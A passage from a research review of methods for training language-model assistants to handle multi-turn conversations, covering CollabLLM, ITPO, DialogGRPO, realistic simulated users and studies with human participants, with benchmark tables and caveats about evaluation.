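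The gains in interactivity are much larger but less informative, because training rewarded interactivity and the judge in the test was instructed to give top marks to an assistant that asks all the relevant questions. The reduction in length is more convincing, because the online DPO model wrote 8% to 18% less text than the prompted one while doing somewhat better on the tasks.

GPT-4o also wrote the initial training conversations, so Llama may have improved partly by imitating a stronger model. The comparison of different rewards is better evidence that looking ahead helps, though it covers only documents. All these figures come from a small 2024 model, so they are weak evidence of how much a current frontier model would gain.

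### Ambiguous questions and undecided users

Wu and colleagues also checked whether the model trained on code had learned when to ask for clarification. They used Abg-CoQA, a set of questions about short stories. Some of the questions are ambiguous. In one story, a child visits the zoo with grandparents and then goes home. The question "Where did they go when they left?" could refer to leaving the zoo or to the grandparents leaving the child.

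The trained model asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions, compared with 16% for the untrained Llama and 15% for GPT-4o. But it also failed to answer 28% of the clear questions directly, up from 10%. Its average accuracy across the two kinds of question rose from 53% to 63%, so training helped overall on this test. It might not help users who mostly ask clear questions.

Clarifying questions also rely on users knowing what they want. *DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested CollabLLM with a simulated user who doesn't. Such a user can't say what tone an essay should have, but might recognize the right tone in a draft. The score is the share of the user's hidden preferences that a model uncovers within five turns, excluding those that every model or no model uncovered.

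CollabLLM scored 37.3 on creative writing, 45.8 on technical writing and 43.0 on drawing. The original Llama 3.1 8B scored slightly higher on all three, with 38.2, 49.1 and 45.6. Kim and colleagues attribute this to CollabLLM often asking questions that the simulated user couldn't answer.

Their own method gives a reply one point for each preference it uncovers and subtracts up to one point for length. The trained model learns to offer options when the user is vague and to refine a single draft when the user is specific. With supervised training followed by DPO, it scored 42.4, 49.0 and 51.6. The test suits this method because the same kind of simulated user supplied the training reward. However, the researchers report that the model also matched or beat the baselines, including CollabLLM, when tested with CollabLLM's own simulated user.

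### ITPO: dividing one final score among the turns

CollabLLM has to simulate several continuations of the conversation for every reply it scores. *Implicit Turn-wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) avoids this with ITPO, which runs each conversation to the end, scores it once and then estimates how much each turn contributed.

The estimate comes from a second model, which starts as a copy of the model in training and learns to predict the final score. Each token gets a small reward:

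r = β × log(p / p₀)

Here p is the probability the second model gives the token, p₀ is the probability from a frozen reference model, and β sets the scale. Training adjusts the second model so that the sum of these rewards over a conversation, converted to a number between 0 and 1, predicts the final score as well as possible. Text typical of successful conversations therefore earns positive rewards, and nobody has to label turns as good or bad.

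Rewards for single tokens are erratic. In one tutoring conversation, words such as "with" and "please" earned high rewards at some points in training and low ones at others. ITPO adds up the token rewards within each turn, and these totals stabilize much sooner. In the same conversation, the early turn that cleared up an ambiguity ranked highest after only 20 training steps.

A normalized version, Norm-ITPO, uses the totals to divide up the final score:

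reward for turn k = R × exp(sₖ / η) / Σ exp(sⱼ / η)

R is the final score, sₖ is the total for turn k, and η, set to 0.4, controls how unevenly the software divides the score. If a successful conversation has R = 1 and three turns with totals of 0.6, 0.2 and 0, the turns receive 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14. If the conversation fails completely, R is 0 and every turn receives 0, so the formula can't identify which turn caused the failure.

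The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B on math tutoring, document writing and medical consultations, with Qwen2.5-14B as the simulated user. They combined ITPO with three reinforcement learning methods, PPO, GRPO and RLOO. Both GRPO and RLOO compare several attempts at the same task. The table compares Norm-ITPO with training on the final score alone.

| | Math accuracy | Documents (BLEU) | Medical score |
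| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained | 25.8 | 25.0 | 25.5 |
| PPO, final score only | 26.8 | 40.6 | 58.4 |
| PPO, Norm-ITPO | 27.2 | 45.2 | 62.4 |
| GRPO, final score only | 26.4 | 39.3 | 66.4 |
| GRPO, Norm-ITPO | 31.1 | 42.8 | 71.7 |
| RLOO, final score only | 29.1 | 37.4 | 65.1 |
| RLOO, Norm-ITPO | 32.5 | 44.8 | 69.2 |

Norm-ITPO did better in all nine comparisons, usually by 3 to 8 points. On documents and medical consultations, reinforcement learning on the final score produced most of the improvement over the untrained model, and dividing that score among the turns added a smaller amount.

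The paper's largest figure, a 34.4% gain on math with RLOO, is for a combined score that subtracts about 5 points per 1,000 tokens. Accuracy itself rose by 12%. More than half of the combined gain came from replies getting shorter, from 1,440 tokens to 620.

Simpler ways of dividing the score sometimes did nearly as well. With GRPO on documents, having a language model judge each turn's contribution gave a BLEU score of 42.5, compared with 42.8 for Norm-ITPO. With RLOO on math, dividing the score randomly gave 30.0, slightly above the results for both the undivided score and ITPO without normalization. Still, the learned totals seem to reflect the quality of the turns. Three experts picked the best and worst turn in each of 32 conversations. Norm-ITPO matched 48 of their 64 choices and Gemini 3 Pro matched 58, compared with about 16 expected by chance.

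How much ITPO gains over CollabLLM is unknown. Wang and colleagues describe CollabLLM as ordinary PPO with simulated continuations, but they didn't test it. Their nearest baseline is PPO on the final score alone, which has no look-ahead. The two papers use the same sources for documents and math, but the trained models and simulated users differ, so the scores aren't comparable.

### Looking ahead without a simulator during training

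*Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (Zhang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) presents a more recent method, which does the simulation in advance. The researchers started with real requests to a commercial assistant and removed information from them. For example, a request to summarize an article in five bullet points about its economic implications becomes "Help me work on this article". Because the researchers know what is missing, they can measure how much of it a model recovers.

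Their method, DialogGRPO, builds a map of possible conversations before training starts. At each point, a strong model that knows the missing details proposes several questions, a simulated user answers them, and the software records which details each answer reveals. Paths that have revealed the same details merge, which keeps the map manageable. Each question then gets this reward:

reward = value of the details revealed at once + average final score of sampled paths from that point

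The final score is a measure of how well the answer covers the user's full request, minus a penalty for each question. The coverage term has a cap, so a single question that reveals many details can't dominate the score. The model then trains on the finished map without further simulation.

The table shows the results for Qwen3.5-27B. The first and third columns are for requests that had lost both their purpose and some of their details. Coverage runs from 0 to 1 and falls if the answer omits or invents details.

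| | Asks when the request is vague | Asks when the request is complete | Coverage, vague requests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained | 2.0% | 1.6% | 0.38 |
| Prompt to ask questions | 47.2% | 42.8% | 0.50 |
| Supervised training on the best paths | 85.6% | 6.4% | 0.63 |
| DialogGRPO | 91.2% | 5.2% | 0.67 |

The prompt made the model ask questions almost indiscriminately, while both kinds of training taught it to tell vague requests from complete ones. Supervised training provided most of the gain. Looking ahead still mattered, because DialogGRPO's coverage fell to 0.60, below that of the supervised version, when the researchers removed the second term of the reward. This result supports CollabLLM's central idea on a newer and larger model.

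Larger models still tend to guess. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro asked a question in fewer than 11% of the same vague cases. DialogGRPO's advantage shrank on unfamiliar data. On AmbigQA, a set of factual questions, the trained Qwen model asked for clarification on 16% of the ambiguous ones, up from 1%. Zhang and colleagues regard their gains as an upper bound, because their simulated user always answers a relevant question.

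Other 2026 methods evaluate a question by the user's response to it. *InfoPO* (2026) hides the user's reply and measures how much this changes the probability of the model's next action. If the change is small, the question probably wasn't worth asking. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026) keeps the reward for final success and adds credit based on the user's reaction. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) trains the simulated user to rate the assistant after every turn.

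### Better collaboration and the SHARDED gap

A model can improve its score on these tests by getting more information from the user, by making better use of what it has, or, under CollabLLM's reward, by being briefer and more engaging. The recovery rate is meant to measure only the second, because SHARDED and CONCAT contain the same facts. A model that learns to ask about melting snowballs has gained a useful skill, but it has not necessarily become better at discarding the answer "3 hours" when the user gives the melting rate.

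None of the papers on CollabLLM, DiscoverLLM, ITPO and DialogGRPO compares SHARDED with CONCAT or FULL, and their results can't be converted into such a comparison. CollabLLM raised Llama's math score from 11.0% to 16.5%, but the paper gives no score for the same problems in a single message. Training would have closed 61% of the gap if that score were 20%, but only 14% if it were 50%. Even with that score, the comparison would be loose, because the simulated user may never have revealed the whole problem.

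The nearest evidence comes from reinforcement learning on sharded tasks, without look-ahead or a reward for interactivity. Zheng and colleagues found that 100 steps of GRPO with a reward only for success closed 9% of Qwen2.5 7B's gap to FULL. Li and colleagues also measured performance on SHARDED and CONCAT. Their reward for abstaining teaches some of the same behavior as CollabLLM, but a model can earn it without asking a useful question.

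*Found in Conversation* shares two authors with CollabLLM and measures the gap directly, but it doesn't compare the two training methods. Running CollabLLM on the same sharded problems should be feasible, since Kim and colleagues have already used it as a baseline, and would show whether learning to ask questions also helps a model use the answers.

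## Tests with realistic simulated users and with human participants

Almost every score for a remedy so far comes from conversations with a simulated user who supplies the facts, answers politely and stays until the end. Real people leave details out, change their minds, move on to other questions and sometimes give up, but they also notice mistakes and complain about them. A remedy could therefore do better or worse with people than on a benchmark.

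### How real users differ from simulated ones

*PersonaForge* (2026), a paper on simulating users, draws on 16,000 sessions with AI agents, half of them from the internal logs of a deployed assistant. In these sessions, users rarely gave the full task at the start, but the conversations used to train that assistant all had a single turn.

Estimates of how often people revise a request differ widely. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) sorts the user messages in the WildChat collection. About 27% open a conversation, 40% make a new request, 31% ask for another attempt and 1% give praise. In a different collection, *ThoughtTrace* (2026) classes only 3% of messages as retries or revisions and 57% as extensions of the earlier task. Much of this difference may come from the labels, since "make the opening warmer" could count as a revision or an extension.

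Production data has the same ambiguity. *When Agentic Retrieval Fails Silently* (2026) reports a reformulation rate of 44% in a creative assistant's chat and 33% in an ordinary image gallery. Gallery users were mostly trying a better search, while chat users mostly wanted to change what the assistant had made ("make it bluer"). The recorded abandonment rate in chat, 59.5%, is too high because the software logged exports made after leaving the chat as new sessions and counted those users as having given up.

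*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared people with simulated users on 165 tasks from τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark in which an agent changes flight bookings or handles shop orders. A language model normally plays the customer. The researchers gave that role to 451 people, kept the agent the same, and then tested 31 language models as the customer.

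Their index of realism runs from 0 to 100 and averages six measures. Four compare behavior: writing style, the amount of information in each message, requests for clarification, and reactions to errors. The others compare how often the agent succeeds and how users rate it afterwards. For each behavior, the score is:

similarity = 100 × 2 × (smaller rate) / (sum of the two rates)

For example, if people showed frustration in 20% of conversations and a simulated user showed it in 5%, the score would be 40. Separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. The best model, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. GPT-4o-mini, which plays the user in both SHARDED and CollabLLM's training, scored 72.1.

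The simulated customers were too cooperative and too alike. They gave more of their information at the start, showed little real uncertainty, and changed course without complaint after an agent's mistake, where people would have objected. The agent succeeded more often with them than with people. They also rated the agent too highly, and GPT-5.1 overrated its overall quality by 18% of the rating scale. The human participants were themselves paid to act out a written task, so customers with their own money at stake may be even more difficult.

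SHARDED avoids one of these faults because its script reveals at most one fact per turn, but it has the others. Liu and colleagues, who tested the mediator, acknowledge that users in current benchmarks follow a fairly uniform logic and that the mediator's rules capture only coarse patterns of behavior.

### Users who revise the request or switch tasks

To the gradual disclosure that SHARDED tests, Tack and colleagues added revisions, in which the user replaces an earlier detail, and switches, in which the user moves to a related task that shares some facts. They cite *SWE-chat* (2026), a log of developers' sessions with coding agents that now holds over 229,000 prompts, as evidence that real users do both.

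They wrote each conversation backwards from an existing benchmark problem. GPT-5.1 first separated the problem into a goal and a set of facts, which together made up the user's request as of the last turn. It then invented earlier turns that lead to that request. Jay's problem might start with a question about how many snowballs he will have after two hours if he makes 30 an hour. The user then corrects the 30 to 20, switches to asking when Jay will have 60, and adds the melting rate. The correct final answer is still 5 hours, so the benchmark's original scorer can grade the model's answer.

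GPT-5.1 also checked the invented material, for instance by confirming that facts added for an earlier task didn't change the answer to the last one. Most user messages came from templates with openings such as "Wait, I need to correct that". A language model made the wording more natural only in the search conversations. The method therefore captures changes in what users want better than it captures how they write or react.

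The main test used each kind of change twice and had seven user turns. The table shows percent accuracy, first for the complete task in a single message and then for the changing conversation.

| | Arithmetic | Database | Search | Software repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.1 | 98.0 → 82.0 | 72 → 66 | 49 → 34 | 72 → 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 99.0 → 83.0 | 77 → 61 | 53 → 50 | 80 → 62 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.0 → 80.5 | 80 → 71 | 65 → 57 | 86 → 80 |
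| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.0 → 82.0 | 75 → 72 | 51 → 40 | 86 → 84 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 96.5 → 78.5 | 76 → 53 | 36 → 15 | 76 → 76 |
| Grok 4.20 | 97.5 → 79.5 | 75 → 67 | 50 → 33 | 84 → 0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 97.0 → 75.5 | 72 → 66 | 44 → 30 | 82 → 70 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 96.5 → 79.5 | 75 → 68 | 55 → 52 | 86 → 72 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 95.5 → 73.5 | 61 → 56 | 17 → 5 | 56 → 0 |

The zero scores on software repair reflect the test's limits more than lost requirements. Agents could make only 100 tool calls per turn, and some, including GPT-5.1, used them all exploring the code. The researchers raised the limit to 200 for DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.6, which reached it more often, so DeepSeek got its unchanged score under the higher limit.

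The arithmetic results are more surprising. Every model lost between 16 and 22 points on school problems that it had almost mastered, and GPT-5.5 did no better than GPT-5.1. The losses are similar across very different models, possibly because some of the conversations leave it unclear what the user finally wants. No people answered the same conversations, so this can't be checked against a human score.

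In arithmetic, switching tasks lowered GPT-5.5's score the most. With two changes of one kind, the model scored 96 when the user revealed facts, 97 when the user revised them, and 87.5 when the user switched tasks. On search, gradual disclosure alone had cut its score to 46, while task switches gave 62. Surprisingly, it scored 57 when the conversation combined all three kinds of change, which is higher than with gradual disclosure alone. The longer conversation allowed more searches in total, which may have helped, though some of the difference could be chance.

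Length alone doesn't explain the losses. GPT-5.1 scored 87.0% on arithmetic in four-turn conversations with one change of each kind. It scored 87.5% when three added turns repeated earlier messages, but 82.0% when the seven turns included further changes instead. When the researchers asked GPT-5.1 after each turn to state what the user currently wanted, it was right 98% of the time after two disclosures and 96% after two revisions, but only 82% after two switches, so in arithmetic it often loses track of which question it should answer.

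### Reminders and training for changing requests

Tack and colleagues also tested remedies on a smaller scale, trying two reminders with GPT-5.5 on the database task. One added a sentence to every later message telling the model to list all applicable conditions before answering. The other restated the current goal and conditions in full, with outdated values removed.

Both reminders helped. In conversations with two task switches, the full restatement raised accuracy from 65% to 75%. A single message (FULL) scored 80%, so the restatement recovered 67% of the lost accuracy. It also scored below the single message in every other kind of conversation. To write the restatement, the simulator had access to exactly what the user still wanted, which ordinary software lacks. A plain snowball would repeat Jay's outdated rate of 30 snowballs an hour alongside the corrected 20.

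Extra reasoning made little difference. GPT-5.1 scored 83.0% in its instant mode and 82.0% with reasoning on arithmetic with changing requests, and 64% and 66% on the database task. Training had a larger effect, raising Qwen3-4B from 64% to 76% on arithmetic conversations with changing requests after fewer than 50 steps of GRPO with a reward for the correct final answer. Its single-message score went from 94% to 95%. The gain in conversations closed 40% of the original 30-point gap between the two scores, though the training and test conversations used the same kind of problem and the same templates.

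### Simulators trained on human messages

A model trained to be a helpful assistant is an odd choice for playing a vague or stubborn user. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) trained a model called UserLM-8b for the role. They had GPT-4o summarize what the user wanted in each of about 344,000 WildChat conversations, leaving out the details. UserLM learned to write the user's next message from that summary and the conversation so far, and to produce a marker when the real user had stopped replying.

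The summary has to be vague, because a model given all the details would only repeat them. It still has to include a goal, so that the model can steer the conversation towards a problem that researchers want to test.

UserLM resembles real users more closely than prompted assistants do on most of the researchers' measures:

| | GPT-4o as user | UserLM-8b | Real users |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Variety of words in opening messages | 74% | 95% | 94% |
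| Accuracy in ending the conversation (F1) | 1 | 64 | – |
| Probability of human authorship, from an AI-text detector | 3% | 80% | 90% |
| Stays in the user's role when the assistant asks for the answer | 39% | 94% | – |
| Keeps to the original goal when the assistant suggests another | 71% | 95% | – |

Larger assistants were not consistently better at playing users. GPT-4o beat GPT-4o-mini on only two of the six measures in this evaluation, whereas the 8-billion-parameter UserLM beat the 1-billion-parameter version on all six.

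The researchers then had GPT-4o help UserLM with 65 math and programming tasks, in a setup based on Laban's. GPT-4o's average score was 57.4% with UserLM as the user, compared with 74.6% when GPT-4o played the user and 73.2% when GPT-4o-mini did. If UserLM simulates people better than prompted models do, tests with prompted models have considerably overstated how capable assistants are in use.

But the 17-point difference may include failures with causes other than getting lost. The simulated users revealed between 76% and 86% of the required information, depending on the simulator, so an assistant could fail because it never received a fact it needed. It could also fail because the user added demands that weren't in the original task, such as a name for a function or a ban on certain built-in commands. UserLM did this far more often than GPT-4o (43.8% against 1.1%). These scores therefore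 can't be used to calculate a recovery rate.

UserLM's realism also depends on the setting. On Zhou and colleagues' customer-service tasks, it scored 62.0 on the index of realism, about 10 points below GPT-4o-mini. It fell furthest behind the prompted models on how it shared information, scoring 50.8 compared with GPT-4o-mini's 84.7. UserLM was trained on open-ended chats with a short goal, which probably prepared it poorly for a customer's long list of instructions, order numbers and constraints.

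### CollabLLM with 201 crowdworkers

Two groups have also had people use assistants trained with simulated users. The earlier study, by Wu and colleagues, tested CollabLLM, the method that rewards a reply based on how the conversation turns out. They recruited 201 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for paid online tasks, to write a blog post, a short piece of fiction or a personal statement.

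Each participant chose a topic and made notes on it, then worked with one anonymous assistant for at least eight exchanges. The assistant was Llama 3.1 8B without further training, the same model with a prompt to ask clarifying questions, or CollabLLM. If random assignment split the participants evenly, about 67 used each assistant. Participants rated the conversation from 1 to 10 after every three exchanges, and rated the document and the whole interaction at the end.

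| | Untrained Llama | CollabLLM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Participants who rated the document at least "good" | 88.5% | 91.4% |
| Participants who rated the document "very good" | 39.3% | 56.9% |
| Participants who found the assistant highly engaging | 42.6% | 63.8% |

The paper reports that CollabLLM increased user satisfaction by 17.6%. That number matches the percentage-point difference between the two assistants' shares of "very good" ratings, so it doesn't seem to mean that average ratings rose 17.6%. The shares of ratings that were at least "good" differed by only 3 points.

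Participants spent 10.4% less time with CollabLLM than with the untrained model. Conversations averaged 28 minutes, so this saves about three minutes. They spent 15.6% less time with CollabLLM than with the prompted version, which implies that prompting the untrained model to ask questions made the work about 6% slower. One user of the prompted assistant complained that it "asked me the same questions over and over."

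The study's most relevant evidence on losing track is how ratings changed over time. The untrained model's ratings fell between the sixth and ninth exchanges, while the other two assistants' ratings rose, and CollabLLM's were the highest throughout. But the untrained model's ratings may have fallen because people grew tired of an assistant that never asked them anything, even if it remembered all they had said. One participant reported having to repeat information already given to CollabLLM, so it didn't avoid the problem entirely.

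The instructions probably favored assistants that ask questions, because participants were told to answer the assistant's questions and to share their notes gradually rather than all at once. Participants also had to complete eight exchanges, whereas an ordinary user can leave after an unwelcome question. The study therefore only partly answers the objection that tests don't penalize waiting. It did measure the user's time, and CollabLLM still did better on that measure.

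### Changing only the simulated user in training

CollabLLM's results don't show whether a more realistic simulated user would have produced a better assistant. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested this by training several copies of the same assistant, Qwen2.5-3B, and changing only the user it practiced with. All the simulated users were based on a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B:

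- **Role-play:** The model follows CollabLLM's own prompt for playing a user.
- **Role-play with real openings:** The first message comes from a real WildChat conversation, and the model writes the rest.
- **Role-play with personas:** Openings are also real, and the prompt varies the user's manner. Some users are impatient, some type carelessly, and some ask things the assistant can't know or do.
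- **Fitted to human messages:** Openings are real again, and the model has been trained on WildChat users' messages, much like UserLM.

Two language models read each finished conversation and scored the assistant's helpfulness from 0 to 10. The average score was the reward for training the assistant with GRPO. One training run used about 100,000 simulated conversations of up to five exchanges.

For the human test, the researchers recruited 283 people through Prolific, another site for paid studies, and used the same three kinds of writing task as CollabLLM's study. Each participant saw replies from two anonymous assistants side by side. At every turn, they picked the better reply and explained why, and the conversation continued from that reply. Each conversation lasted at least five turns. At least 90 people compared each pair of assistants.

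The assistant trained with the role-playing model won 50.6% of comparisons with the untrained one, counting ties as half. The 95% confidence interval runs from 46.5% to 54.9%, so the training had no detectable effect on people's preferences. The assistant trained with the fitted simulator won 58.1% of comparisons with the untrained one (54.3% to 61.8%) and 57.3% with the one trained with role-play (53.4% to 61.1%). Its lead tended to grow in later turns.

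A 58% win rate is a modest improvement, since people still preferred the untrained assistant in about two of every five comparisons. Participants often described the winning assistant as more personal and attentive to context, but disliked the length of its answers when they had asked for something short. Some noted that the untrained assistant lost earlier details as the conversation went on.

Suh and colleagues compared more versions on WildBench, a set of 1,024 real conversations in which the assistant writes only the last reply. Each conversation has a checklist of about 11 requirements. Three language models not used in training judged whether the reply met each one.

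| Training | Checklist items met | Wins against the untrained assistant, WildBench | Wins against the untrained assistant, people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 51.1% | – | – |
| Role-play | 53.6% | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| Role-play, real openings | 56.6% | 59.9% | Not tested |
| Role-play, personas | 57.7% | 61.3% | Not tested |
| Fitted to human messages | 61.5% | 68.4% | 58.1% |
| Single replies to real conversations | 61.0% | 67.9% | Not tested |

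Real opening messages account for 3 points of the 8-point gap between role-play and the fitted simulator. The study with human participants compared only the fitted simulator and the plainest form of role-play, so some of the fitted simulator's advantage there may come from its real opening messages rather than from how it continued the conversation. The simulators ranked in the same order on WildBench in a repeat with a 1.5-billion-parameter assistant.

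The last row of the table shows training without a simulated user. The assistant received the beginning of a real conversation, wrote one reply and got a score for it. This did about as well on WildBench as training with the fitted simulator, although WildBench favors this method because the test has the same form as the training. Still, a developer with a large collection of real chats may not need a simulator to get most of this benefit.

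### Larger simulators and unfamiliar users

When the simulated user was only role-playing a persona, using a more capable model did not clearly help. Assistants met 57.7% of checklist items after training with Qwen2.5-14B, 57.5% with the newer Qwen3-14B and 59.2% with Qwen3-32B. A larger simulator did help when it was fitted to human messages. Assistants then met 60.7% of items with a simulator of 7 billion parameters, 61.5% with 14 billion and 64.8% with 32 billion. Suh and colleagues suggest that a stronger role-playing model writes more fluently but not more like a person, while a larger fitted model learns human messages more accurately.

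The researchers also tested each assistant with simulated users that weren't used in its training. The table gives average helpfulness scores, converted to a scale from 0 to 100. The last row shows results for a second fitted simulator, which the researchers trained on newer WildChat conversations that weren't used to train the assistants.

| User in the test | Untrained assistant | Trained with role-play | Trained with personas | Trained with fitted simulator |
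| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Role-play | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Fitted simulator | 60.9 | 72.9 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Second fitted simulator | 61.1 | 73.0 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

The assistant trained with role-playing users scores very well with that kind of user, but its score drops by almost 16 points with the fitted simulator. Every assistant scores lower with the fitted simulator, so it is more informative to compare assistants within a row, where the kind of user is the same. The assistants trained with role-play and with the fitted simulator differ by 0.2 points with a role-playing user and by nearly 10 with the more realistic ones. A study that trains and tests with the same role-playing model would miss this weakness, and that limitation applies to many of the training results in the previous section.

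Even the tests with realistic simulators overstate the benefit of training. The role-play-trained assistant scored 12 points higher than the untrained one in these tests, yet people had no preference between the two. The scores come from the same kind of helpfulness judge that supplied the training reward. The assistant may have learned to give answers that this kind of judge rates highly, and changing the simulated user doesn't correct the judge's biases.

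### Math, coding and keeping to requirements

The fitted simulator helped most on open-ended work. Compared with role-play training, it raised the share of WildBench checklist items met by 12.9 percentage points on creative writing, 11.8 on role-playing and 10.2 on editing. The two assistants did not differ significantly on math or on coding and debugging.

The researchers also grouped the checklist items by what each item tested. Compared with the untrained assistant, the assistant trained with the fitted simulator wrote clearer, more detailed replies in more neutral and considerate language. The training made no significant difference to the accuracy of numbers, the correctness of code, or whether replies kept to the requested length and format. Those groups are closest to the failures that Laban's benchmark measures. Suh and colleagues conclude that the training improved how the assistant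 engages with users but had little effect on its ability to solve problems.

The result doesn't rule out a benefit for SHARDED tasks. WildBench covers many kinds of real requests, and the assistant writes only one reply to a fixed history, so an assistant that had learned to ask a good question early on would get no credit for it.

### Why the two human studies seem to disagree

CollabLLM was trained with a role-playing simulated user, and people preferred it to the original model. Suh and colleagues trained a model with almost the same prompt for the simulated user and found no preference. The studies differ in so many other ways that both results could easily be right.

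| | Wu and colleagues | Suh and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assistant | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5-3B |
| Simulated user | GPT-4o-mini, with the full target document or problem | Qwen2.5-14B, with a short summary of the goal |
| Reward | Task success, interactivity and brevity, with a look ahead at later turns | Helpfulness over the whole conversation |
| Training conversations | Tasks in writing, code or math | General chats |
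| Comparison systems in the human study | Untrained model, with and without a prompt to ask questions | Untrained model, and assistants trained with different simulators |
| Participants' task | Use one assistant for at least eight exchanges and rate it | Choose between two replies at each of at least five turns |

The reward may be the most important difference. Suh's judges followed the instructions Wu's team wrote for a helpfulness score. In the CollabLLM paper, that score was one of the weaker alternatives to the full reward. Wu's team applied it to single replies and Suh's team to whole conversations, so the two uses aren't equivalent. But Suh's role-play assistant got no separate reward for asking questions or being brief, so people had less reason to find it more engaging. CollabLLM may also have gained from imitating GPT-4o early in its training.

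How people gave their opinions could matter almost as much. Asking them to choose between two replies at each turn favors the reply that looks more useful immediately, a bias that Wu and colleagues designed CollabLLM to correct. A rating at the end of the conversation can reflect the work that a question saved later, but someone who has used only one assistant has nothing to compare it with, and a friendly manner may raise every rating.

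Suh's experiment is the stronger evidence about simulators because only the simulator changed, but it isn't a failed replication of CollabLLM. To settle the matter, a study would need to use CollabLLM's reward to train one model with role-playing simulated users and another with fitted ones, then have the same group of people judge both models in the same way.

Neither study measures how much of the multi-turn loss an assistant recovers. The participants' writing tasks had no correct answer, and nobody compared the results with what the same assistant would have written if given the complete request in one message. A person can prefer an assistant for its tone or questions even if it forgets as many requirements as before. A missed requirement also matters less in writing than in code or database work, where a single one can make the whole result wrong.

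### Recaps, restarts and edited histories with real people

A limited search found no studies that tested recaps, fresh starts, condensed histories or self-distillation with human participants or in a deployed product. The evidence for them comes from benchmarks and from language models acting as judges.

The closest substitute for a test with human participants is a test on logged conversations from real users. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* applies its method for rebuilding a conversation to technical WildChat conversations of 5 to 10 rounds. In one comparison of 452 pairs of replies, GPT-5-mini chose the rebuilt version over the baseline 87.8% of the time. It chose a version that kept the history and added an analysis of the assistant's mistakes 91.2% of the time. GPT-5-mini judged each pair in both orders, which rules out a simple preference for whichever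 reply comes first.

These win rates are far higher than the 58% that people gave Suh's best assistant, but a language model's preference is weak evidence of what people would choose. The researchers say a human evaluation "would settle it", since not every judge they tried agreed with GPT-5-mini. The users' later messages were also fixed in advance, so the test can't show whether rebuilding the conversation would have prevented a complaint or caused a new one.

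Researchers could test these remedies on people with existing technology. Participants could receive the facts of a database or coding task and explain them in their own words to an assistant with an ordinary history, an automatic recap or a rebuilt conversation. Researchers could calculate a recovery rate for real people by grading the final answers against those from a single complete message. Counting rephrased requests or abandoned chats in a live product would be cheaper, but researchers might mistake a change of taste for a failure or a finished job for an abandoned one, as the creative assistant's logs show.
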